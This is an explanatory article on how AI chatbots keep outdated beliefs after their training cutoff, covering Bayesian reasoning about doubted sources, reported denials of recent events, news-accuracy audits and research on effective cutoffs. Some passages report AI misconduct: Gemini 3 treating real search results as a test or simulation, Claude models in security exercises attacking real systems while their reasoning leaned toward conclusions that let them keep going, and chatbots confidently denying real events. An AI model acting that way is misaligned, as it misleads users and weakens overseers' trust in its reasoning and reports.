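# Stale priors in AI advisors and lessons from intelligence estimate failures

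## What an AI advisor knows and how evidence should change it

An AI advisor is a language model that people or organisations consult for facts, judgments or recommendations. It learns about the world from text that stops at some date, and people keep using it for a year or more afterwards. By then, what it learned about who governs a country or how a central bank behaves may be wrong. A prior is the probability given to a claim before new evidence arrives. A stale prior fitted the period it came from but no longer fits the present.

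A stale prior does little harm if the model drops it when given newer evidence, but models sometimes fail to do this. In January 2026, some chatbots wrongly denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Intelligence analysts have long made a similar error. They hold to a fixed conception, an assumption about how another party behaves that they use to interpret evidence but no longer test. How closely the two errors resemble each other depends partly on how a language model forms beliefs.

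### Training, cutoff and context

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. If the same name nearly always follows "the president of Syria is" in that text, the model becomes likely to produce that name. The developer doesn't record the fact separately or mark when it might go out of date. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models among the training sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. After pretraining, the model went through post-training to make it a useful assistant.

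A model's parametric knowledge is what training stores in its weights. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points out that retraining a model to correct this knowledge is expensive, and that editing single facts in the weights can also change knowledge the editor meant to leave alone. So the weights mostly stay as they were at release.

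A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training text. Developers do not always give a single date. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave July 2025 as the end of the training data and January 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable". The two dates probably differ because people go on writing about any given month for years, so the training text covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers publish the cutoff to warn users about unreliable answers, and do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model answers reliably on a subject, has to be measured.

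Months pass between a model's training cutoff and its release because post-training and testing take time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the model launched there on 8 September 2026 and will remain available until at least 8 September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. Paleka and colleagues found that the wait between cutoff and release is getting shorter, but models spend longer in use after release. Businesses build software around a particular model and keep that software running. Claude 3 Haiku was trained on text up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists its retirement date as 20 April 2026, about 32 months later.

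Anything newer than a model's training data has to reach it through its context, which is the text it receives when it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's words and any documents. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for a model with a reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026, has a slot for the current date. It also describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The instructions state that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice", so without the notice it would need a search to learn of them.

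Retrieval does the same job on a larger scale. Software searches the web or a database and places what it finds in the context. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that responses leave out events after the cutoff unless such tools are in use, and that ChatGPT has them on by default. Retrieval changes the context but not the weights, so the old belief remains, and the model's answer depends on both that belief and the new document.

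### Regime change

Many new facts pose little difficulty because they continue an old pattern, such as another budget or another election that the incumbent wins. A regime change is a lasting shift in the process that produces events, which makes past patterns misleading. A change of government is one kind. The Assad family ruled Syria for more than fifty years, until rebels took Damascus in December 2024. A model trained on text up to November 2024 would have learned the president's name, along with many patterns in alliances, sanctions and who could sign what, and these patterns all ended together.

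Economic regimes can end just as abruptly. From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by promising to buy foreign currency without limit. Anyone who learned from the next three years of prices would have thought a fall below 1.20 close to impossible. Those prices were accurate, but they depended on the bank's promise. The bank dropped it on 15 January 2015, and the euro lost well over a tenth of its value against the franc that day.

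One such shift can make many answers wrong at once. Paleka and colleagues observe that in forecasting, the result of a US presidential election bears on a large share of the political and economic questions for the following year, and a pandemic bears on nearly all of them. Telling an advisor the new fact therefore corrects only one answer. The advisor has to infer the rest, and it will not do so if it rejects that fact.

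### Bayes' rule with a source in doubt

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a belief. In odds form, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds. The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

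One good report can overturn a strong prior. Suppose an AI advisor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the claim that soldiers have captured a certain head of state, and then a news report of the capture appears in its context. If the probability of such a report is 0.9 when the capture has happened and 0.00009 when it has not, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. The prior odds of 1 to 999 become posterior odds of about 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

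Now let the advisor give some probability $s$ to the possibility that the report is part of a simulation, such as a test or a piece of fiction, which would contain the same words whether or not the capture had happened. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1-s)\times 0.9+s}{(1-s)\times 0.00009+s}$$

The added $s$ hardly changes the top line. On the bottom line it swamps a number that was tiny.

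| Probability that the report is simulated ($s$) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after one report | Ceiling for any number of reports sharing the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 91% | none |
| 0.1% | 826 | 45% | 50% |
| 1% | 89 | 8% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The ceiling in the last column follows from the formula. For a whole stack of reports, 0.9 becomes the probability of seeing the entire stack if the capture happened, and 0.00009 becomes the probability of seeing it if not. The top line is at most 1 and the bottom line is at least $s$, so the ratio is at most $1/s$. At a 1% suspicion, that limit is 100, which raises prior odds of 1 to 999 to at most 100 to 999. Even a thousand articles from the same suspect set of search results therefore leave the advisor's probability that the capture happened at about 9% or less.

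More reports can even lower the figure. Suppose that, if the capture is real, each of ten outlets independently carries the story with probability 0.9. In a simulation, all ten would always carry it, so unanimous coverage is slight evidence of a simulation, and at $s$ = 1% the posterior drops from 8% to about 3%. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. If the odds of guilt are even and there is a 1% chance that the line-up was rigged against the suspect for every witness, no number of unanimous identifications brings the probability of guilt to 95%.

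A source with a separate weakness raises the ceiling on the advisor's confidence. Two reports with independent 1% doubts bring that confidence to about 89%, while two that share the same 1% doubt leave it below 8%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) treats the ordinary case of witnesses who may each lie independently. In its worked example, agreement is a reason to trust each witness more than one would have trusted any of them alone.

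The calculation generously assumes that a simulation would be sure to include this particular report, although someone inventing news could have chosen many other stories. If only one simulation in a thousand would feature this leader's capture, a 1% suspicion of being in a simulation barely matters, and the posterior returns to 90%. "This could be a test" is therefore a weak reason to reject a specific claim, unless a tester would have had a reason to pick that claim.

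### Two routes to resistance

An advisor can resist a true report because its prior against the event is too strong or because it trusts the source too little. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) treats how often the uncommon event happens and how often testimony is wrong as separate unknowns. The user sees a denial either way, but the two errors respond differently to further evidence.

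An overconfident prior gives way as evidence accumulates. If an advisor starts at 1 in 10 million and fully trusts its sources, one report with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises its probability to 0.1%, and a second independent report raises it to 91%. No evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, which E. T. Jaynes, in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), calls too dogmatic even for telepathy. Accumulating reports does not overcome distrust of a source they all share. In the example with $s$ at 1%, the single report raises the advisor's probability that it is in a simulation from 1% to 91%. The advisor has fully accounted for the evidence and become nearly certain of something false. It needs a reason to trust the channel, because more search results of the same kind will not help.

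An outdated prior and a reason to distrust corrections can also work together. Anthropic's instructions for Claude used to state that Donald Trump was the current president, inaugurated in January 2025. The software developer Simon Willison attributes this sentence to the model's denying that Trump was in office, because of its training cutoff and its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. The cutoff left the model with the previous president as its prior, and the false claim gave it a reason to distrust anyone who said otherwise. Willison says this of Claude 4.6, but his account fits an earlier model better. A later version of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Opus 4.6's training data as running to August 2025, well after the inauguration, whereas Paleka and colleagues cite the same sentence in the instructions for a model with a November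 2024 cutoff.

### Why some resistance is right

Strong priors and doubts about sources can both be reasonable. Most startling claims about heads of state are false, and much of what reaches an advisor is far weaker evidence than the report in the example. A rumour that is 20 times more likely to appear if the capture happened than if it didn't raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 2%, so an advisor that believed every such rumour would be wrong about 98% of the time.

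The right strength does depend on the date. If a leader has a 1% chance of leaving office in any given month, a model one month past its cutoff should assign a 1% probability to a change. The probability rises to 13% at 14 months and to over 27% at 32 months, the age Claude 3 Haiku's knowledge reached. A model that does not account for elapsed time will keep using 1%.

Doubt about sources protects against false premises, such as a user asking why a minister resigned when the minister did not resign. It also protects against instructions that attackers hide in web pages and emails, such as a line telling the model to forward the user's private messages. On a benchmark that Anthropic reports, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. Those rates concern planted commands, and a model that has learned to ignore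 commands in a web page may still believe the page's false statements. Augenstein describes experiments in which doctored text persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that do, though a sensible reader would want nearly the opposite.

Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot check without a search, and to point the user to web search. In the worked example, this means withholding a verdict until evidence arrives from a source not subject to the original doubt. The instruction helps only if the model then relies on the search results.

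## Reported cases of chatbots denying recent events

A chatbot can deny a true event because it didn't search for news, or because it found the news and dismissed it. Users see a similar reply in both cases, and press reports tend not to distinguish between them. The best-known denial, in January 2026, seems to have been mostly a failure to search.

### The capture of Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Within hours, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes the replies. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Its model had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the capture. Perplexity, an AI search engine that advertises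 answers drawn from the web in real time, rejected the premise of the question and stated that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

Both wrong replies also offered explanations for Barrett's supposed confusion. ChatGPT's cited sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity's suggested misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". A model whose training text ends in September 2024 has no information about what was on social media in January 2026. It had probably learned that stories like this one usually turn out false, and produced the kind of debunking that usually follows them. An accurate reply would have been that it had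 no information after September 2024 and needed to search.

Sources disagree about why ChatGPT didn't search. WIRED described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for products with a knowledge cutoff, and quoted Marcus, who holds that language models on their own are inevitably stuck in the past. The Tow Center disagreed. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the answers, so the cutoff was probably the same for both.

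The difference was whether the chatbot searched the web. Live searches cost money and slow answers down, so most products do not run one for every question. An automated router triggers searches based on signals in the question and its context, and the companies do not disclose how their routers work. A router can skip a search even when what the model learned in training is not enough to answer the question. The Tow Center calls this a product defect because the companies advertise web search as the feature that keeps answers current.

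Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave WIRED another explanation, saying that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system then spent less computing power on the question and may have answered from stale data. If so, a filter classified the question as suspicious before any model processed a news report. Such a filter would tend to fail when a search matters most, because a question about a real but astonishing event looks a lot like a hoax.

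Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the test, got no such error, and supposed that OpenAI had already patched the problem by hand. Later reports do not fit a single fix very well. The Indian outlet Republic World (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. Most of the answers were accurate, but ChatGPT's was ambiguous, and the article appeared on 5 January, the same day the Tow Center got a correct answer from ChatGPT. In April, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reprinted a long conversation in which ChatGPT still disputed the capture. One blogger's conversation is weak evidence, but together the reports look more like the result of ChatGPT searching only some of the time.

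The training cutoff explains what ChatGPT answered without a search, and the router explains why it didn't search. Neither explains why the wording was so certain, since a model can lack news from 2026 without claiming that nothing happened.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can also reject evidence it has been shown. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, shortly before its release, and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025). Karpathy supplied images, news articles and Wikipedia entries, but the model's replies described all of it as fake and said he had made it with generative AI. They listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries, and when he added Google image results, they cited tiny details in the thumbnails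 as signs of forgery.

Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024 and that it apologised. Karpathy also suspected that he had been using an earlier version with a stale system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If so, those instructions may have supported the wrong year.

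Search was off in this episode and apparently unused in the Maduro test, but Gemini 3 had a stack of documents to go on, while ChatGPT had only Barrett's question. All of those documents had come through Karpathy, and the model replied as if he were a hoaxer, so a single doubt about him applied to all of them, as with the reports in the earlier worked example. The user does not control search results, so suspicion of the user does not extend to them. That would explain why search succeeded where the same sort of material had failed. Karpathy's account is short, though, and a simpler possible explanation is that training had taught the model to rely on its own tools more than on pasted text.

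In an early case from February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which could search the web, where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The film had opened in December 2022. Bing replied that it was not out yet, correctly gave the current date as February 2023, and maintained that December 2022 was still to come. When the user objected, Bing then insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone had a fault. It never corrected itself, and the conversation ended with Bing asking the user to apologise.

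### Search results taken for satire or a test

Gemini 3 also had cases in which search was available but did not resolve its doubt. These are harder to notice because the doubt often appears only in the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering. Google lets users read a lightly summarised version of this reasoning.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on recent events in AI, used Gemini 3 to edit a draft. The system prompt gave the date, 18 November 2025. Gemini's reasoning treated this date as in the future and the newsletter, which is nonfiction, as "a purely fictional scenario". It also treated GPT-5, released by OpenAI that August, as something it could not verify and would have to imagine. Blair received ordinary editing suggestions with no sign of this reasoning. Mowshowitz also cites a user called Williawa, who found that Gemini doubted it was November 2025 in a substantial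 fraction of sessions in Cursor, a program for writing code. In some of these sessions, it also doubted web search results.

Gemini 3 Pro still showed this behavior in February 2026, when another user published a set of its reasoning traces. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning it found "red flags" in the news snippets it had retrieved, because they were dated 2026 and referred to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which it took to suggest "alternate reality or satire". When a search for the leading language models returned pages on GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, it classified them as speculation about future products. For a question about Vance hosting a talk show, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It treated the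 date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of such a test.

Even so, the answers were nearly always reasonable, because the model typically played along and treated the supplied facts as current. This makes the disbelief less harmful than a flat denial, but the model still uses time and computing power to build a hypothetical scenario around a simple question. The disbelief can also make answers less accurate. In the trace for a question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model leaned towards reading the question as a request for predictions, so that it could "search and extrapolate". A user who wanted news could then get some guesses mixed in with it and have trouble telling them apart.

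Gemini 3 also suspected that it was being tested when the questions had nothing to do with dates. Blair reports that it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. It often searched the web to check, and often became more convinced that it was in one. During a casual coding task that needed no search, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at anywhere from 10% to 65%.

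A 99% suspicion makes evidence almost worthless, because setting $s$ to 0.99 in the earlier formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. The formula assumes that a simulation would be sure to contain the evidence. That is about right here, because anyone who built a fake 2026 would fill it with pages dated 2026, so the model cannot use such pages to determine whether the year is real. This may be why search corrected the model in Karpathy's conversation but did little in Blair's. Karpathy's Gemini treated the user as unreliable, and search gave it a source independent of him. In Blair's sessions, the model treated the whole environment as suspect, including the search tool.

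Blair guesses that the model became suspicious because Google trained it so heavily on evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere, and that nobody removed the habit because it raised test scores. The suspicion could also be a side effect of training the model to resist hidden instructions in web pages, since attackers often try to get a model to accept strange claims about its situation. Both explanations are plausible, and the traces don't show which is right.

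A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation can also come from its instructions rather than from old training text. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models in security exercises had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. Their instructions had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Like Gemini in its traces, the models explained away signs that their situation was real.

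Anthropic's investigation also shows the risk of reading too much into reasoning traces. The company at first accepted that its models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. After a closer look, it concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let the models continue the task, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. Gemini's remarks about satire may likewise be a poor guide to what produced its answers. However, the model generated these arguments with accurate search results in its context, which rules out a simple lack of information.

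### How often news answers are out of date

These cases don't show how often chatbots deny recent events. People post the conversations that surprise them and rarely post correct answers, so the reports could overstate the problem. They could also undercount it because some errors go unnoticed. Blair's newsletter, for example, would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the edits. Audits avoid part of the problem by asking several products a fixed list of questions and grading every answer.

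The largest such audit for news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. The rate of significant accuracy problems ranged from 18% to 22% across the four products.

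Outdated information was one of the most common faults, but the 20% figure also covers others, including invented details, altered quotations and misread sources (see also the press release, EBU 2025). The share of answers that were seriously wrong because they were out of date must therefore be below 20%, and the share that flatly denied a recent event must be lower still. This upper limit is loose, and it applies to products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their developers have long since replaced.

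The individual errors are more informative than the total. The table draws on the audit and its companion, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the errors by type.

| Chatbot and broadcaster | Answer in May or June 2025 | True position | What the answer cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Yle (Finland) | Francis is the pope | Francis died in April; Leo XIV succeeded him | A source with the correct information |
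| Copilot, NOS/NPO (Netherlands) | Francis is the pope, and he died on 21 April 2025 | As above | Wikipedia's article on Francis |
| Gemini, Radio France | Trump's re-election is a possibility | Trump won in November 2024 | A White House page with the correct information |
| Copilot, CBC (Canada) | NATO has 30 members | 32, since Sweden joined in 2024 | A CBC article from 2023, accurately reported |
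| Copilot, BBC | A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | The report was almost 20 years old | A BBC article from 2006 |
| Gemini, RTP (Portugal) | The idea of astronauts stuck in space is a misconception | Two had spent nine months in orbit instead of eight days | Nothing |

Copilot's errors about NATO and bird flu come from retrieving old documents and reporting them faithfully. Even a model without stale priors could make that mistake if nothing prompted it to check the date. The answers about the pope and Trump are closer to a stale prior, because they gave old facts even though the cited pages contained the current ones. A citation does not prove that the model had the whole page in its context, so some of these may be failures to fetch the relevant passage. That cannot explain Copilot's answer on the pope, which gave the date of Francis's death and still named him as the current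 pope.

Gemini's reply about the astronauts most resembles the Maduro denials. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had stayed on the International Space Station for just over nine months after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that no astronauts were stranded and listed possible reasons for the user's confusion, including science fiction films and misinformation. The Finnish broadcaster Yle received a similar answer. Gemini's training cutoff may not explain the error, since the malfunction had been in the news since the summer of 2024, about a year before the question. Chatbots apparently make such denials about older events too, so a confident denial does not by itself prove a stale prior.

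The audit gives some support to the idea that chatbots have more trouble with facts that change. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, against 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But the question with the highest rate, 48%, was whether Trump was starting a trade war, which requires judgment as well as current facts.

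Chatbots had also become less likely to decline to answer. They refused 0.5% of the 3,113 questions in the full set, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU cites a similar finding from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later as they adopted web search. Web search lets chatbots answer more questions, but a chatbot that hardly ever declines will also answer when its search has failed or never ran.

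On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025. The earlier round used paid versions of some of the products and the later one used free versions, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

Two audits from August 2026 tested newer products, mainly for the opposite error of accepting false claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories and repeated them less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is a strength, but a chatbot that rejected every startling claim would also have passed the test, and it would have denied Maduro's capture. An audit that mixed true and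 false startling claims would measure both errors.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published its own articles on them. The errors after publication matter more for stale priors, because by then a correction was on the web. The models may have failed to find it, or found it and given it too little weight. Only experiments that control what a model retrieves can separate these explanations.

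## Tests of how models store the date and outdated facts

Without a search, a model's answer depends on what its weights store about the date and about facts that have changed. Researchers have tested both with retrieval switched off. The tests help distinguish a model that never learned the newer fact from one that learned it but still gives the older one, two failures that look the same to a user.

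### Measuring the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data*. A model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, is the date of the version that the model fits best. To measure it, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

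Three models trained on a collection called the Pile best fitted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, which is also the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The developers of another model, RedPajama, included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

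They trace the lag to two causes. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new crawl picks up many old pages. Developers also run software to remove repeated text, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site from their data, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites. It best fitted versions from around January 2020, although its crawls ran to early 2023.

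Both causes favour older text. A page from 2019 can appear in every crawl from 2019 to 2023, while a page from January 2023 can appear only in the last one. By the cutoff, people have also not finished writing about the months just before it.

Training text can name a former officeholder far more often than the current one. Suppose websites publish 1,000 pages a month naming the current holder of some office. One person holds it for eight years, and a successor takes over six months before the training cutoff. The training text then has 96,000 pages naming the first person and 6,000 naming the successor, a ratio of 16 to 1 before counting duplicates. A model that relied only on frequency would name the first person as the current holder.

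Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found a lag like this in Meta's Llama 2, whose pretraining text ran to September 2022. They tested it on questions with at least five different answers since 2000, and it scored best when graded against the answers for 2019. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small set of questions paired with their 2022 answers. They chose questions that the model already had some chance of getting right, so that the training would teach it few new facts. On other questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, even though the questions mentioned no date. The weights must already have held a lot of newer information that the model was not using.

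Measuring perplexity requires a model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models rarely provide in full. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead test models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They tried to keep only questions that nobody could have answered before the news came out. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer, and a statistical method finds the dates at which the average score drops abruptly. The table gives their results for six models released in 2024 and 2025.

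| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Abrupt drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
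| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The dates for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, differ the most. Its score dropped ten months before its stated cutoff, and the date it gave when asked was two years before that drop. Asking a model for its cutoff is evidently an unreliable way to find it. Models also differ in how they handle questions about later events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after the last drop in its score, whereas gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and answered most of the rest incorrectly.

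Several models have two drops. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these may mark separate phases of training, for instance a main phase ending in early 2023 followed by a lighter update. Their results make this doubtful for the first drop, because at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same fortnight. It seems more likely that the web data they all use changed, or that the difficulty of the questions did.

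Refusals complicate this method, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff even when its weights hold some of the answers. In a possible example, Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They caution that it could have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. They also point out that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and that post-training on users' ratings of answers, which developers collect later, can add a little newer information.

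The lag between the end of a model's training data and its reliable cutoff may be shrinking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists January 2026 for both, whereas the two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were six months apart. These are the developer's own figures, and a single date can miss differences in how current the model's knowledge is across subjects.

### Two senses of the current year

A model also needs an estimate of the current year, even just to choose between "is" and "was". van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this estimate in two ways and found that the results can differ. Much of their work uses OLMo 2, a family of small models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

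Their first measure, the associative year, is the earliest year from 1950 to 2050 for which a model gives present and future verb forms a higher probability than past forms. For each year, the researchers give the model a prompt such as "In 1960 there", which doesn't mention the current date. They then compare the total probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the total for "is", "are" and "will". For 1960, the past forms are much more probable.

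The declarative year is the year the model states. To measure it, the researchers average the model's replies to ten prompts that call for the current year, such as a request for a story that begins with the year.

Across 13 base models (models without post-training), the associative year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. Over half of that error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, which was five years out. The other twelve missed by less than five months on average. Estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method were 2.71 years out on the same models. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method identifies the version of Wikipedia a model predicts best, which can date from long before the training cutoff.

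Models acquire the two years at different stages of training. The associative year forms in pretraining, which for OLMo 2 has two stages with different text. Between those stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the version with 1 billion parameters and from 2022 to 2024 in the version with 7 billion. The researchers also counted how often each year appears alongside past, present and future verbs in the training text, and the counts shifted in much the same way. Post-training left the associative year roughly unchanged.

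Before post-training, models hardly have a consistent declarative year, the year they give when asked. At the end of pretraining, the smaller model's replies averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers to instructions, every reply was 2023. The years in those examples strongly affect the reply. When the researchers added 200 to every year in them, the model answered 2223.

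The researchers then tried to change both years at once. They fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that stated the current year, and tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the stated one in 94.6% of cases. The associative year matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. If the prompt gives the year as 2200, the model will usually answer "2200" when asked for the year, but still treat 2100 as the future when choosing a verb.

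Two stronger methods, the fine-tuning on examples with shifted years and weight editing, did no better at changing both. Weight editing alters selected weights directly to implant a new association. The researchers tried each method with eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Year stated in the system prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% of 351 targets |
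| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all 8 targets | Exact for 1 target, within three years for 3 |
| Weight edit aimed at the declarative year | Exact for all 8 targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the associative year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all 8 targets |

The model's internals offer a partial explanation. In OLMo 2 7B, the choice of tense depends on a small part of the model's internal state at the position of the year. Replacing that part with the corresponding part for another year changes the tense. For the declarative year, which the model states when asked, the researchers found no location that was consistent across wordings of the question. There is therefore little reason to expect an edit to one to affect the other.

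The year is easier to change in larger models, though not consistently. In Qwen 3.5 27B, a year in the system prompt changed the declarative year every time and the associative year for 53.3% of targets. No other model tested got above 40% on the associative year, and Gemma 3's rate was lower with 27 billion parameters (25.6%) than with 4 billion (39.9%). All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

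A stuck associative year might explain cases like Gemini 3's, in which the system prompt gave the date and the model's reasoning treated it as the future. But van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini or show that a wrong associative year leads to bad advice. One of their experiments suggests that a model's associative year is only loosely linked to how current its facts are. They asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that recur, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff on only 4% of prompts and an outdated answer on 81%, even though their associative year was close to the cutoff. Verb tense can apparently be up to date in a model whose facts are not, so correcting the associative year might do little for the facts.

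### Newer facts that lose to older ones

A model sometimes holds a newer fact in its weights and still favours the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict. For a question $q$ with an older answer $a_{\text{old}}$ and a newer answer $a_{\text{new}}$, their definition has two conditions:

$$P(a_{\text{old}}\mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}}\mid q)$$

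$$P(a_{\text{new}}\mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}}\mid q, c)$$

Here $c$ is a cue giving a date after the change. The model favours the predecessor when asked who a country's president is, but strongly favours the successor when asked who the president was as of 2023.

The researchers took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The changes cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Software checked each record, for example to confirm that one term began when the previous one ended. The researchers tested four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

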